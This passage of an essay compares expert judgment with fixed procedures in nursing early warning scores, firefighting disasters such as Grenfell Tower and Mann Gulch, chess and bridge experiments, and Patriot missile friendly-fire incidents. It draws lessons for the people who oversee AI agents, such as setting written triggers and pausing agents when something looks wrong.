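Nurses' worry predicts deterioration, but this does not prove that patients do better when nurses can act on it against a rule. *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022), a large Danish trial, came closer to testing this. It randomized groups of patients, rather than individuals, to either the standard score or a version that nurses could adjust according to their own assessment of the patient. Within 30 days, 4.6% of patients died under the adjustable score and 4.3% under the standard one.

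The difference is small and gives no sign that nurses' adjustments saved lives. It also doesn't show that judgment is useless, since nurses in both groups could still talk to colleagues and call doctors. But if a fixed score seriously impaired skilled nurses, as Benner's theory implies, letting them adjust it should have had some visible benefit.

One possible reason is that nurses were reluctant to use their freedom. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* reports on focus groups held at six Danish hospitals in 2019. The nurses found the scores meaningful for identifying patients who were getting worse and helpful for working with other professions. The lack of flexibility frustrated them, but they were also afraid of making mistakes when they modified a score. An engineer who is allowed to depart from a script may likewise rarely do so, because a mistake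 made by following the script is easier to defend.

### An AI system that reads nurses' charting

Another way to use nurses' judgment is to detect it automatically. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that other staff rarely read these comments. The paper describes the model behind CONCERN, an AI system that analyzes when and how often nurses make their assessments. Every hour, CONCERN calculates a risk score for each patient that the whole care team can see.

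In 2025, Rossetti and colleagues reported a year-long randomized trial of CONCERN in 74 hospital units across two American health systems. The trial included 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care, according to Patient Safety Solutions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by about 36%.

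Patients in the CONCERN group were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, which may be how the system helped. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* states that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, which would give staff time to move patients before it was too late. The researchers originally reported that the system also shortened hospital stays by about 11%, but a 2026 correction reduced that figure to about 4%.

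CONCERN is good evidence that nurses notice things that matter and that hospitals fail to use some of this knowledge. But the trial did not compare experts with a procedure. The system combined the judgments of many nurses, new and experienced, and applied one formula to all of them, much as Grove and Meehl had suggested clinics do with their experts' views. It also depends on nurses continuing to decide for themselves whom to check. If they started checking only the patients with high scores, the scores would reflect the system's own influence on the nurses.

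Few other warning systems have results this good. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomized trials of alerts and monitoring, and pooled deaths from six of them, not including CONCERN. Compared with standard care, the odds of death were 9% lower with rule-based alerts and 22% higher with alerts from predictive models. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

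A prediction helps only if someone acts on it. Yin and colleagues point out that a model can identify the right patients and still make no difference, because nobody is clearly responsible for responding or because the staff already know about them. In one trial of an AI display, clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds that had it, evidently because they wanted it for the patients they were already worried about. This spoiled the comparison with the other beds.

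### Who may override an alert

A nurse may think a patient is in danger when the warning system shows no problem, or may think the system has raised a false alarm. Hospitals tend to treat these two kinds of disagreement very differently.

Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analyzed 22 articles and found that early warning tools often include worry as a criterion, so a nurse can call for help even when the other signs are normal. This rule relies on the nurse's judgment, but the nurse may not have the power to make anyone respond. In the Mayo Clinic study, even when a nurse's worry rose to the highest level during a shift, a doctor or other clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

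Dismissing an alarm can be much harder. Lisa Bannon reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse with 15 years' experience at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An AI system flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis, partly because of a high white blood cell count. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukemia, which can also raise the count. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an exception, and Beebe said she could face discipline if she overrode an alert and was mistaken. She drew blood for testing, and the patient did not have sepsis.

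Leukemia resembles Meehl's broken leg because anyone could confirm it in the patient's record and its effect on the blood count is well known. A good procedure would let a nurse dismiss the alert for a reason like that. But an unnecessary blood test usually does far less harm than untreated sepsis, so a hospital has some reason to make it harder to dismiss an alert than to raise one. The same asymmetry makes sense for AI agents. An employer could let any engineer pause an agent on a hunch, but require a reason that a colleague can check before anyone approves a request the software has flagged.

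Even once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, a hospital will still have to decide whether the nurse at the bedside or a doctor on the telephone is the overseer who may disregard an output.

Strict rules can also change what nurses pay attention to. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarizes an Australian review of 23 articles on early warning scores. The review found evidence that nurses rely heavily on the scores instead of assessing the patient. If so, a hospital could lose the independent judgment it needs when a score is wrong, even though it formally allows nurses to raise the alarm.

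Much less is known about what happens to patients after a nurse overrides an alert. Yin and colleagues could not determine whether the effects of alerts depended on staff acknowledging them or responding as intended, because the trials reported only group results. They recommend that future trials record how clinicians respond and why some do not. Without those records, a hospital can't tell a nurse who correctly dismisses false alarms from one who has stopped reading alerts.

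## What happens when an event falls outside the procedure? Evidence from firefighting

Nurses who disagree with a warning score are usually looking at an illness that their hospital has treated many times, but firefighters sometimes face a fire that neither their procedures nor their experience prepared them for. They may have only minutes to notice this, give up a plan that normally works and find another. The 1980s fireground study provides little evidence about such cases, because its officers recognized the situation at four out of five decision points.

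### The fire at Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 25-story apartment building in west London. Its fire strategy was for residents to "stay put" unless the fire was in their own home. This advice depends on compartmentation, which means that the walls, floors and doors around each apartment contain a fire until firefighters put it out. When compartmentation works, most residents are safer at home than on a smoky staircase.

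In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower. Builders had recently covered the outside of the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. The fire spread into the panels before firefighters entered the kitchen. This timeline comes from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019).

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
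|---|---|
| 12:54 | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
| 1:09 | The fire breaks out into the panels |
| 1:27 | Flames reach the roof |
| 1:30 | A caller on the 22nd floor reports fire entering an apartment |
| 1:50 | 168 of the 297 people in the building have escaped |
| 2:35 | The control room decides to tell all callers to leave |
| 2:47 | The commander at the scene withdraws the "stay put" advice |

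The inquiry counted 71 deaths. Its chairman, the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, found that commanders should have decided to evacuate the tower between 1:30 and 1:50, and that this would probably have saved lives. Inside Housing's *‘Stay put’ advice failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports that Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, put the failure of "stay put" at 1:26. Moore-Bick's times are later because he was judging when a commander should have recognized the failure.

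According to the inquiry, the stairs stayed mostly free of smoke until about 1:50. Commanders therefore had about 25 minutes to notice that the advice had failed and use the stairs while they were still fairly clear. They had less time if Lane was right that smoke filled the stairs from 1:40.

Michael Dowden, a firefighter with 14 years' service, was in command for almost all of that time. He had come to an ordinary kitchen fire, and his crew seemed to have put it out. But from outside he could see flames climbing the building, and between 1:27 and 1:31 he raised his request for fire engines from 15 to 25. He later told colleagues that he had "felt helpless" by then. He still kept fighting the fire and did not consider evacuating the building.

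### Did the commanders cling to the procedure?

One explanation is that commanders could not abandon a rule that had always worked. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that "stay put" had become "an article of faith" in the London Fire Brigade. Richard Welch, who took charge for a few minutes around 2:00, thought callers were panicking about smoke from open windows. Andrew O'Loughlin, in command from about 1:56 to 2:44, assumed the apartments on one corner were safe, although people in some of them had already called for help. Both men were explaining away clues, as Klein had described firefighters doing in the 1990s.

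This is only part of the explanation. Commanders were already free to depart from procedures, so giving them more freedom would not be the remedy. The brigade's policy on high-rise fires stated that a full evacuation might be necessary in a "stay put" building, and that commanders should keep re-evaluating the advice given to callers. The commanders relied on the best-known part of the procedure and overlooked the part about what to do if that part failed.

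The other explanation is that nobody had prepared them to use that part. National guidance called for an evacuation plan in case "stay put" became untenable, and for training commanders on when to evacuate. The inquiry found that Grenfell Tower had no such plan and that, with perhaps one exception, none of the officers who attended had any training in evacuation. Four of the crew managers who arrived first had 52 years of service between them, but none had learned how to fight a fire in a building's outer panels.

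A commander who wanted to evacuate would also have had to improvise. The building had no alarm or loudspeaker system that could reach everyone, so firefighters would have had to knock on doors, floor by floor, while the control room told callers to leave. Moore-Bick thought the lack of a plan must have discouraged Dowden from even considering an evacuation. People may be slower to recognize a problem when they don't know what they would do about it.

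The fire was much less new to the brigade than to its crews. In 2016, brigade staff prepared slides on fires in the outer walls of tall buildings, including one in west London that August. In May 2017, a senior officer warned every London borough about the danger. Yet Dany Cotton, the head of the brigade, told the inquiry that her organization would not develop training for "something that simply shouldn't happen". She compared such a fire to a space shuttle landing on the Shard, a London skyscraper.

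Missing training doesn't explain everything, because several people without it saw the need to evacuate. At about 1:40, a firefighter was using a loudhailer to tell residents to leave. At or shortly after 2:00, another officer, Daniel Egan, said the brigade should withdraw the advice to stay put. Andrew Roe, who had no training in mass evacuation either, withdrew it within minutes of taking command at 2:44, because he could see that no apartment was reliably safe.

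But by then the evidence was far stronger than at 1:30. Roe had also just arrived, as had Joanne Smith, who reached the control room at 2:15 and helped make the decision there 20 minutes later. They may have found it easier to abandon the plan because they had not spent the past hour carrying it out, though two people are too few to test this.

A lack of preparation explains Dowden's delay better than stubborn attachment to the procedure does. Several officers with more experience or higher rank stood near him, saw what he saw and did not advise him to evacuate the building. Moore-Bick inferred that Dowden was meeting the brigade's own standards and blamed his training, not his ability. Attachment to the procedure explains more of O'Loughlin's delay, because he was much more senior, arrived when the fire was plainly out of control and heard some of the calls for help on his radio.

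O'Loughlin's case also shows how following one procedure can stop someone noticing that another has failed. He spent most of his command inside a vehicle setting up a command structure, apparently in line with policy. At 2:41, he learned to his complete surprise that 58 adults and 16 children were trapped. Control room staff had been taking calls from these people for over an hour. They could not see the building, but the calls had convinced them that nowhere inside was safe.

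Moore-Bick reached these conclusions without expert evidence on how the brigade should have fought the fire, and he accepted that an evacuation would have put lives at risk. But 46 people escaped after the control room changed its advice at 2:35, when the stairs were much worse, so it is hard to believe that an evacuation an hour earlier would have been hopeless.

If commanders were mainly held back by attachment to the rule, they need encouragement to override it. But if the main problem was lack of preparation, they need both more procedure and more skill: a plan for when the first plan fails, and practice in recognizing when it has failed. The case for better preparation is stronger, because the brigade's rules already allowed an override. An employer who tells engineers to pause an AI agent that acts suspiciously should likewise tell them what to do if it keeps running.

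Moore-Bick's many recommendations included changes to evacuation planning and equipment. Some of the recommendations in his 2019 report were still outstanding more than six years later, according to the British government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026).

### Mann Gulch and the escape fire

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyzes the fire of 5 August 1949 at Mann Gulch, a steep valley in Montana. Unlike the people in charge at Grenfell Tower, who were slow to see that the plan had failed, the leader at Mann Gulch saw that his plan had failed and found a way to survive, but his crew did not understand him.

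Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near what they expected to be a "10:00 fire", one they could have under control by ten the next morning. Their radio broke when its parachute failed to open. They met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone, ate supper and set off down the valley toward the river, where they would be safe. At about 5:40 p.m., their foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the valley 200 yards ahead and was coming toward them.

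Dodge turned the crew around and led them up a steep slope through dry grass. The flames were 30 feet high, moving at about 7 miles an hour, and gaining on the men. Dodge shouted to the crew to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the burned patch, where the main fire would have little left to burn.

Nobody joined him. A survivor thought he heard the second in command say, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here." They all ran for the top of the ridge, and 13 men died. Dodge survived in the ashes. Two others, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, reached safety through a gap in the rocks.

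Weick argues that the crew had lost the ability to make sense of events. Their belief in a "10:00 fire" and the calm behavior of their colleagues led them to discount what they saw. The foreman was eating supper and another man was taking photographs, which suggested to the others that the fire was not serious. Dowden's colleagues may have reassured him in the same way by not objecting to his plan.

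The crew also stopped working as a group. Before the danger was clear, Dodge had gone ahead to scout and left his deputy to lead the men, who became confused and spread out. Later, Dodge ordered them to drop their tools, which took away much of what made them a fire crew. Weick suggests that by the time Dodge lit his fire, the men no longer saw him as a leader whose strange orders they should obey, and some thought he had gone mad.

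Weick's account is persuasive but hard to verify. He took the facts from *Young Men and Fire*, a 1992 book by Norman Maclean, who began gathering documents 27 years after the fire. Dodge had died long before then, and most of the men whose thoughts Weick describes had died on the hillside. A simpler explanation is that the men had moments to decide, could hardly hear, and had never learned that a person could survive by lighting another fire. Running was a reasonable choice given what they knew, and it saved two of them.

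Dodge's fire is still impressive evidence for expert judgment. He had been with the Forest Service longer than anyone else in the crew, but had worked mostly in forests, where an escape fire would burn too slowly to help. There is no evidence that he had heard of escape fires. Under extreme pressure, he seems to have worked out the idea from a general understanding of how fires burn.

But one man's insight could help the others only if they understood it or trusted him. Firefighters have since learned about escape fires in training, so a crew today might recognize the order. As with the neonatal nurses' signs of infection, beginners could then learn what one expert had worked out. Similarly, if an engineer suddenly shuts down every AI agent for a reason nobody else understands, a colleague may turn them back on.

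The cause of a disaster may arise before people start interpreting events. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020), prompted by a fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013, points out that research since Weick has concentrated on what follows "enactment". In enactment, people's actions shape the situation they then have to understand. For example, O'Loughlin's decision to stay in the command vehicle determined which signs of failure he could see.

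### The ten Standard Firefighting Orders

In 1957, after a series of deadly fires, the Forest Service tried to prevent more with a short list of rules. A task force reviewed 16 fires from the previous two decades and wrote ten Standard Firefighting Orders, partly modeled on the armed forces' General Orders (National Wildfire Coordinating Group, *Revision of the Ten Standard Firefighting Orders*, 2003). The Firefighting Orders include keeping informed about the weather, posting lookouts when there is possible danger, and identifying escape routes and making them known.

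Most of the orders are about staying informed, keeping in contact and having a way out. Few tell a crew how to fight a particular kind of fire, so the orders matter even when the fire is unlike any the crew has seen. If Dodge's men had known an escape route at every point on their walk, they might not have needed to understand why the fire was behaving strangely.

Firefighters have long disagreed about how binding the orders are. When the consulting firm TriData surveyed 1,000 of them in the late 1990s, some called the orders guidelines and others called them hard and fast rules. Official descriptions vary too. *Standard Firefighting Orders and 18 Watchout Situations* says crews should implement the orders systematically in all fire situations. California Professional Firefighters' *Ten Standard Orders and 18 Watch Outs* calls them "basic ten guidelines".

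The dispute became more serious in the 1990s, when accident investigators began to list the orders that crews had broken. After the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado killed 14 firefighters, the official investigation found that crews had compromised eight of the ten orders. Four firefighters died in the 2001 Thirtymile fire in Washington State, and prosecutors later charged the man in command with manslaughter, so breaking a guideline could now help send someone to prison.

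Finding broken orders after a disaster is weak evidence that breaking them caused it. Investigators would also need to know how often crews break the same orders on fires where nobody gets hurt. Some orders are almost impossible to keep when a fire surprises a crew. For example, crews must know what the fire is doing at all times, so a surprised crew has broken that order by definition. By contrast, the order to post a lookout is one a supervisor can check before anyone gets hurt.

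In 2003, the wildfire agencies restored the orders' original sequence, which they had changed in 1987 to make the first letters spell "FIRE ORDERS". The sequence matters because the tenth order is to fight the fire aggressively, "having provided for safety first". A crew that follows the list in order has to deal with weather, lookouts, escape routes and communication before it attacks.

In 2005, the Forest Service developed a doctrine that treats the orders as principles that need judgment, not as absolute rules. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Origin of the 10 and 18* now describes them as "consistent best practices". Treating the orders this way makes it easier for an experienced crew to adapt, and for investigators to ask why a decision made sense at the time instead of counting violations. However, a tired crew leader may find it easier to talk himself out of a principle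 than a rule. The change also doesn't help anyone notice that a fire has become unusual, which they must do before they can adapt to it.

A sensible compromise would be to require firefighters to follow the orders that someone can check in advance, such as posting a lookout, and leave the rest to judgment. The same division would work for AI agents. An employer could insist that nobody approves a change without a tested way to undo it, but treat "understand what the agent is doing" as a goal.

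### When experience gets in the way

Disasters are biased evidence about experts, because people rarely investigate fires in which the commander noticed the problem early. Experiments with games avoid this bias, and researchers can also change the rules and compare experts with beginners.

Frensch and Sternberg (1989), in *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, had expert and novice bridge players play modified versions of the game against a computer. Both groups soon got used to superficial changes, such as new names for the suits. In a structural change, the next round was led by whoever had played the lowest card, instead of by the winner as usual. This disrupted the experts more than the novices at first, presumably because the experts' plans depended more on the old rule, but the experts recovered with practice.

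The experts' performance dropped more than the novices', but from a much higher level, so they didn't necessarily become worse than the novices. The bigger drop suggests which changes an experienced overseer should worry about. A new layout for permission prompts is like renaming the suits. If a new version of an agent asks for access in different circumstances, that is like changing who leads, and it is more dangerous if the prompts look the same as before.

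Experts can also miss a better answer when the rules stay the same. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), chess players had to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a famous pattern that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three. Many strong players saw the famous pattern and missed the shorter win. Players found the three-move win much more easily in a nearly identical position where the famous pattern did not work.

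The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, or roughly 600 points lower on the chess rating scale. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% against them. The effect shrank as skill increased, so the best players were the most flexible. This is evidence against the idea that expertise itself makes people rigid, but few employers can staff a night shift with people of comparable skill.

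*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, a second 2008 paper by the same researchers, tracked players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. Their first idea was still guiding their attention without their knowledge. O'Loughlin may likewise have believed he was keeping an open mind about evacuation.

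These experiments are limited evidence about emergencies. The chess players' first solution still won the game, while "stay put" left people in danger. The bridge players were also told that the rules had changed. An overseer who isn't told has a harder task, and their shift may end before they can adapt.

### Can a written trigger help people notice?

Noticing that a situation no longer fits a familiar pattern is a different skill from handling familiar situations well. Psychologists include it in adaptive expertise, along with the ability to work out a new response. The fire officer who ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed had noticed such a mismatch. He could act without knowing the cause because leaving was safe whatever it was.

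If people's attention keeps returning to their first idea, telling them to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. Another approach is a written trigger, a condition set in advance for when someone should stop and reconsider the plan. Whoever writes the trigger only has to specify a sign that something has gone wrong, whereas most procedures require their author to foresee what the problem will be.

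Calls from trapped residents could have been such a sign at Grenfell Tower. In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, another London apartment building, killed six people and led to four calls in which operators had to give survival advice. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry identified at least two such calls by 1:30 and about 20 by 1:50. A rule to reconsider "stay put" at the fifth call would therefore have taken effect during the period when Moore-Bick thought commanders should have acted.

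A good threshold is easy to choose after the event. A trigger set at five calls might also go off in fires where "stay put" is still the best advice, and an unnecessary evacuation could send people into smoke. This is a reason for the trigger to start a review instead of an automatic evacuation. In that review, a named person would have to quickly compare the calls with reports from crews inside the building.

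Someone also has to apply the trigger. O'Loughlin told the inquiry that a fire needing 40 engines would mean evacuating the whole building. Grenfell became a 40-engine fire shortly after 2:00, while he was in command, and he still did not order an evacuation. Welch had requested the extra engines, mistakenly believing that he was the commander. O'Loughlin had a good threshold, but nobody was responsible for telling him that the fire had crossed it.

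Brigade policy set written thresholds for who should be in charge. A fire with 16 engines was supposed to have an assistant commissioner in command, but Dowden, a much more junior officer, was still in command about 20 minutes after requesting 25 engines. The fire had grown faster than senior officers could get there. A rule that transfers command to someone who has not yet arrived may have no effect when it is most needed.

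The National Park Service's *Firefighting Orders and Watch Out Situations* describes 18 warning signs that are more specific and cautionary than wildland firefighters' ten orders. One is being unable to see the main fire and not being in contact with anyone who can. A crew can recognize that situation without knowing why the fire is dangerous. But investigators found that crews at South Canyon had failed to recognize or respond properly to 12 of the 18, even though the list had existed for a long time. Knowing the warning signs doesn't guarantee that people will use them while they are busy fighting a fire.

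Software could do the counting for someone who oversees AI agents. It could alert the night-shift engineer when three agents ask for wider access within an hour, or when an agent is running on a new model the engineer has never supervised. It could also pause the agents and call a colleague who hasn't been working on the problem and so isn't committed to a first idea. Pausing agents is usually much safer than evacuating a tower, so an employer can set a fairly low threshold. But an alert that goes off every night will soon cause the same fatigue as too many permission prompts.

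None of these cases is a controlled test of written triggers, so the benefit of triggers is plausible but unproven. Triggers also work only for failures that produce a sign someone thought in advance to count. Trapped residents phone for help in almost any kind of fire, but an AI agent that makes wrong changes within its existing permissions may never send an unusual request.

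## Do trained routines give crews control of automated weapons? Evidence from military command

Air defense crews can have even less time than fire commanders, and armies prepare them with drills. A crew repeats a procedure until everyone can carry it out quickly from memory under stress. Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, is a hard test for drills because its software can identify targets and fire at them without human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

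### What Patriot does automatically

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one by its flight path and other features. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

- **In semi-automatic mode,** the software picks out threats but fires only if an operator approves.
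- **In automatic mode,** the software fires unless an operator stops it.

The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Otherwise, automatic mode gives them few chances to influence what the system does.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode, and it then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

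### The Tornado with a silent transponder

Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio signals, a system called IFF (identification friend or foe). Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The object met all the software's criteria for such a missile, so they fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

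The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defense, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). US Central Command agreed, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

Many of the causes lay outside the Patriot crew's control. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the Tornado's crew did not know about. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a second kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

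The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it had less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different moments. The difference matters because a crew could use a minute to radio a neighboring unit, but in ten seconds it could do little more than follow the drill.

British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or how to recognize a false alarm, so they had little reason to doubt the missile symbol.

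### The order that launched a missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They had units leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on Patriot's screens. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the units under his command were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

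The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a slightly different account of the error, reporting that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, several people believed what their screens showed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight.

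The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it relied on people remembering which mode the system was in. An engineer overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake. They might pause the agent to get a second look, then resume it just to ask a question, forgetting that it still has permission to carry out its queued changes.

### What the 18% figure means

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that 18% of engagements were friendly fire. With so few engagements, the percentage is very imprecise, and one fewer mistake would have cut it to 10%.

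The figure also doesn't measure the danger to a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights.

Both figures can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for this example. It would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights, along with nine correct warnings. The software would correctly identify 99.99% of friendly flights, but almost a third of its missile warnings would be false. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, four false alarms would hardly reduce how much a crew should trust a warning.

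The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. It thought largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. It still judged Patriot's missile defense, the task its drills and automation were designed for, a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

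### Why drilled crews trusted the software

In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defense asked Hawley's team what had caused the incidents. The team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without checking that a person could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information.

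Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized their training for emphasizing "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The Army treated fighting an air battle as a routine to master, much like setting up the equipment, so crews who were good at the routine believed they were ready for combat.

Hawley calls software "brittle" when it cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and argues that drills had made the crews brittle in the same way. If so, the crews could not make up for the software's weaknesses. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone has to press a button.

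Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so this diagnosis is more than hindsight. Years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley's team did not compare drilled crews with crews trained differently, so it could not show that better judgment would have saved either aircraft.

Better procedures might have saved the Tornado. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure. Narrower criteria in the Patriot software would also have helped. None of these changes requires a missile crew to work out within a minute that its software is wrong. The crew's drill had no good step for detecting a false alarm, which is partly a fault in that drill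 rather than in drills generally.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley's team wanted crews to have both routine and adaptive expertise. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, define routine expertise as reliable performance in situations with little ambiguity. Adaptive expertise lets a crew switch from working automatically to solving a problem when the situation is unfamiliar. Crews with only routine expertise tend not to notice when they need to switch.

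Hawley and Mares did not want to abolish drills. They proposed teaching the basics first, with standard scenarios and "no tricks", until a crew could handle them reliably. Adaptive training would then build on that foundation:

- Crews face confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody has told them about.
- An expert explains immediately afterwards what they got right or wrong, and why.
- Instructors replace a scenario after about three uses, because crews begin to recognize it and play it like a game.
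- People train in the crews they will serve with, and learn to share information and back each other up.

This training has its own risks. If crews rehearse the two accidents from 2003, they may learn to spot only those. If they see too many false alarms, they may stop trusting software that is usually right. Hawley and Mares want crews to avoid both blind faith in the software and general mistrust of it, but they do not specify how often a training scenario should include a software error.

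They were most concerned about training time, citing a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. As an example, they compared one Patriot battalion's program with two similar jobs.

| Job | Time to certification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot crew member, entry-level standard | 180 days after joining the unit |
| US Patriot crew member, highest standard | 270 days after joining the unit |
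| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for high-altitude routes | 28 to 40 months |

The comparison is inexact because the American soldiers had been through Army schools before joining the unit. But the gap is large, and people in Patriot units called the entry-level certificate a "learner's permit".

The 5,000-hour rule is not a finding about Patriot crews. As Kahneman and Klein pointed out, practice builds skill only when the feedback is good, and a crew might go years without a real engagement. Training scenarios are therefore essential, because they may be a crew's only chance to find out that it was wrong.

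### What the Army changed

After accepting that Patriot is not always right, the Army added more checks on decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting the Army also added, called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the improvised standby rule and let crews keep their launchers ready without risking an automatic launch.

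Weapon Safe deals well with the F/A-18 error, where nobody had meant to fire. It would help much less when a crew trusts an incorrect display. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

The changes to training were more limited. Hawley's team tested its approach with soldiers from a working Patriot unit and got good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but Armed Forces Journal reports little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army's personnel system also kept moving people to new posts before they became proficient.

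In 2006, the Army tested new software meant to fix the problems from Iraq, and crews again fired on friendly aircraft in the exercises. Hawley reports that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. This suggests that the new software did not remove the need for skill, although the test can't show how a well-trained crew would have performed.

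A later project tried to teach beginners how experts think. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a computer course in which soldiers make decisions in an imaginary air battle, choose the facts that influenced those decisions, and compare their answers with those of experienced operators. After a little over two hours on the course, 20 soldiers rated their own skills higher in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six.

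People's ratings of their own skills are weak evidence, and the study had no comparison group. The soldiers' answers about their earlier training are more informative. Fifteen of the 20 said their unit's engagement training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures, and 14 said it often or always had them analyze information to counter wrong classifications. By then, the training evidently combined drills with critical thinking.

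Soldiers also disagree with Hawley about the main danger. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers, including trainers and evaluators, to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. On average, the soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest (6.9 out of 8) and automation bias second to last (3.0).

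One explanation is that people do not notice their own automation bias. The technical specialists among the soldiers, who tended to know the system best, worried more about this bias than the others, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. An operator who doesn't know how the software classifies a missile also has no basis for doubting its classification. Teaching overseers when and why the system fails is therefore likely to achieve more than telling them to "be critical".

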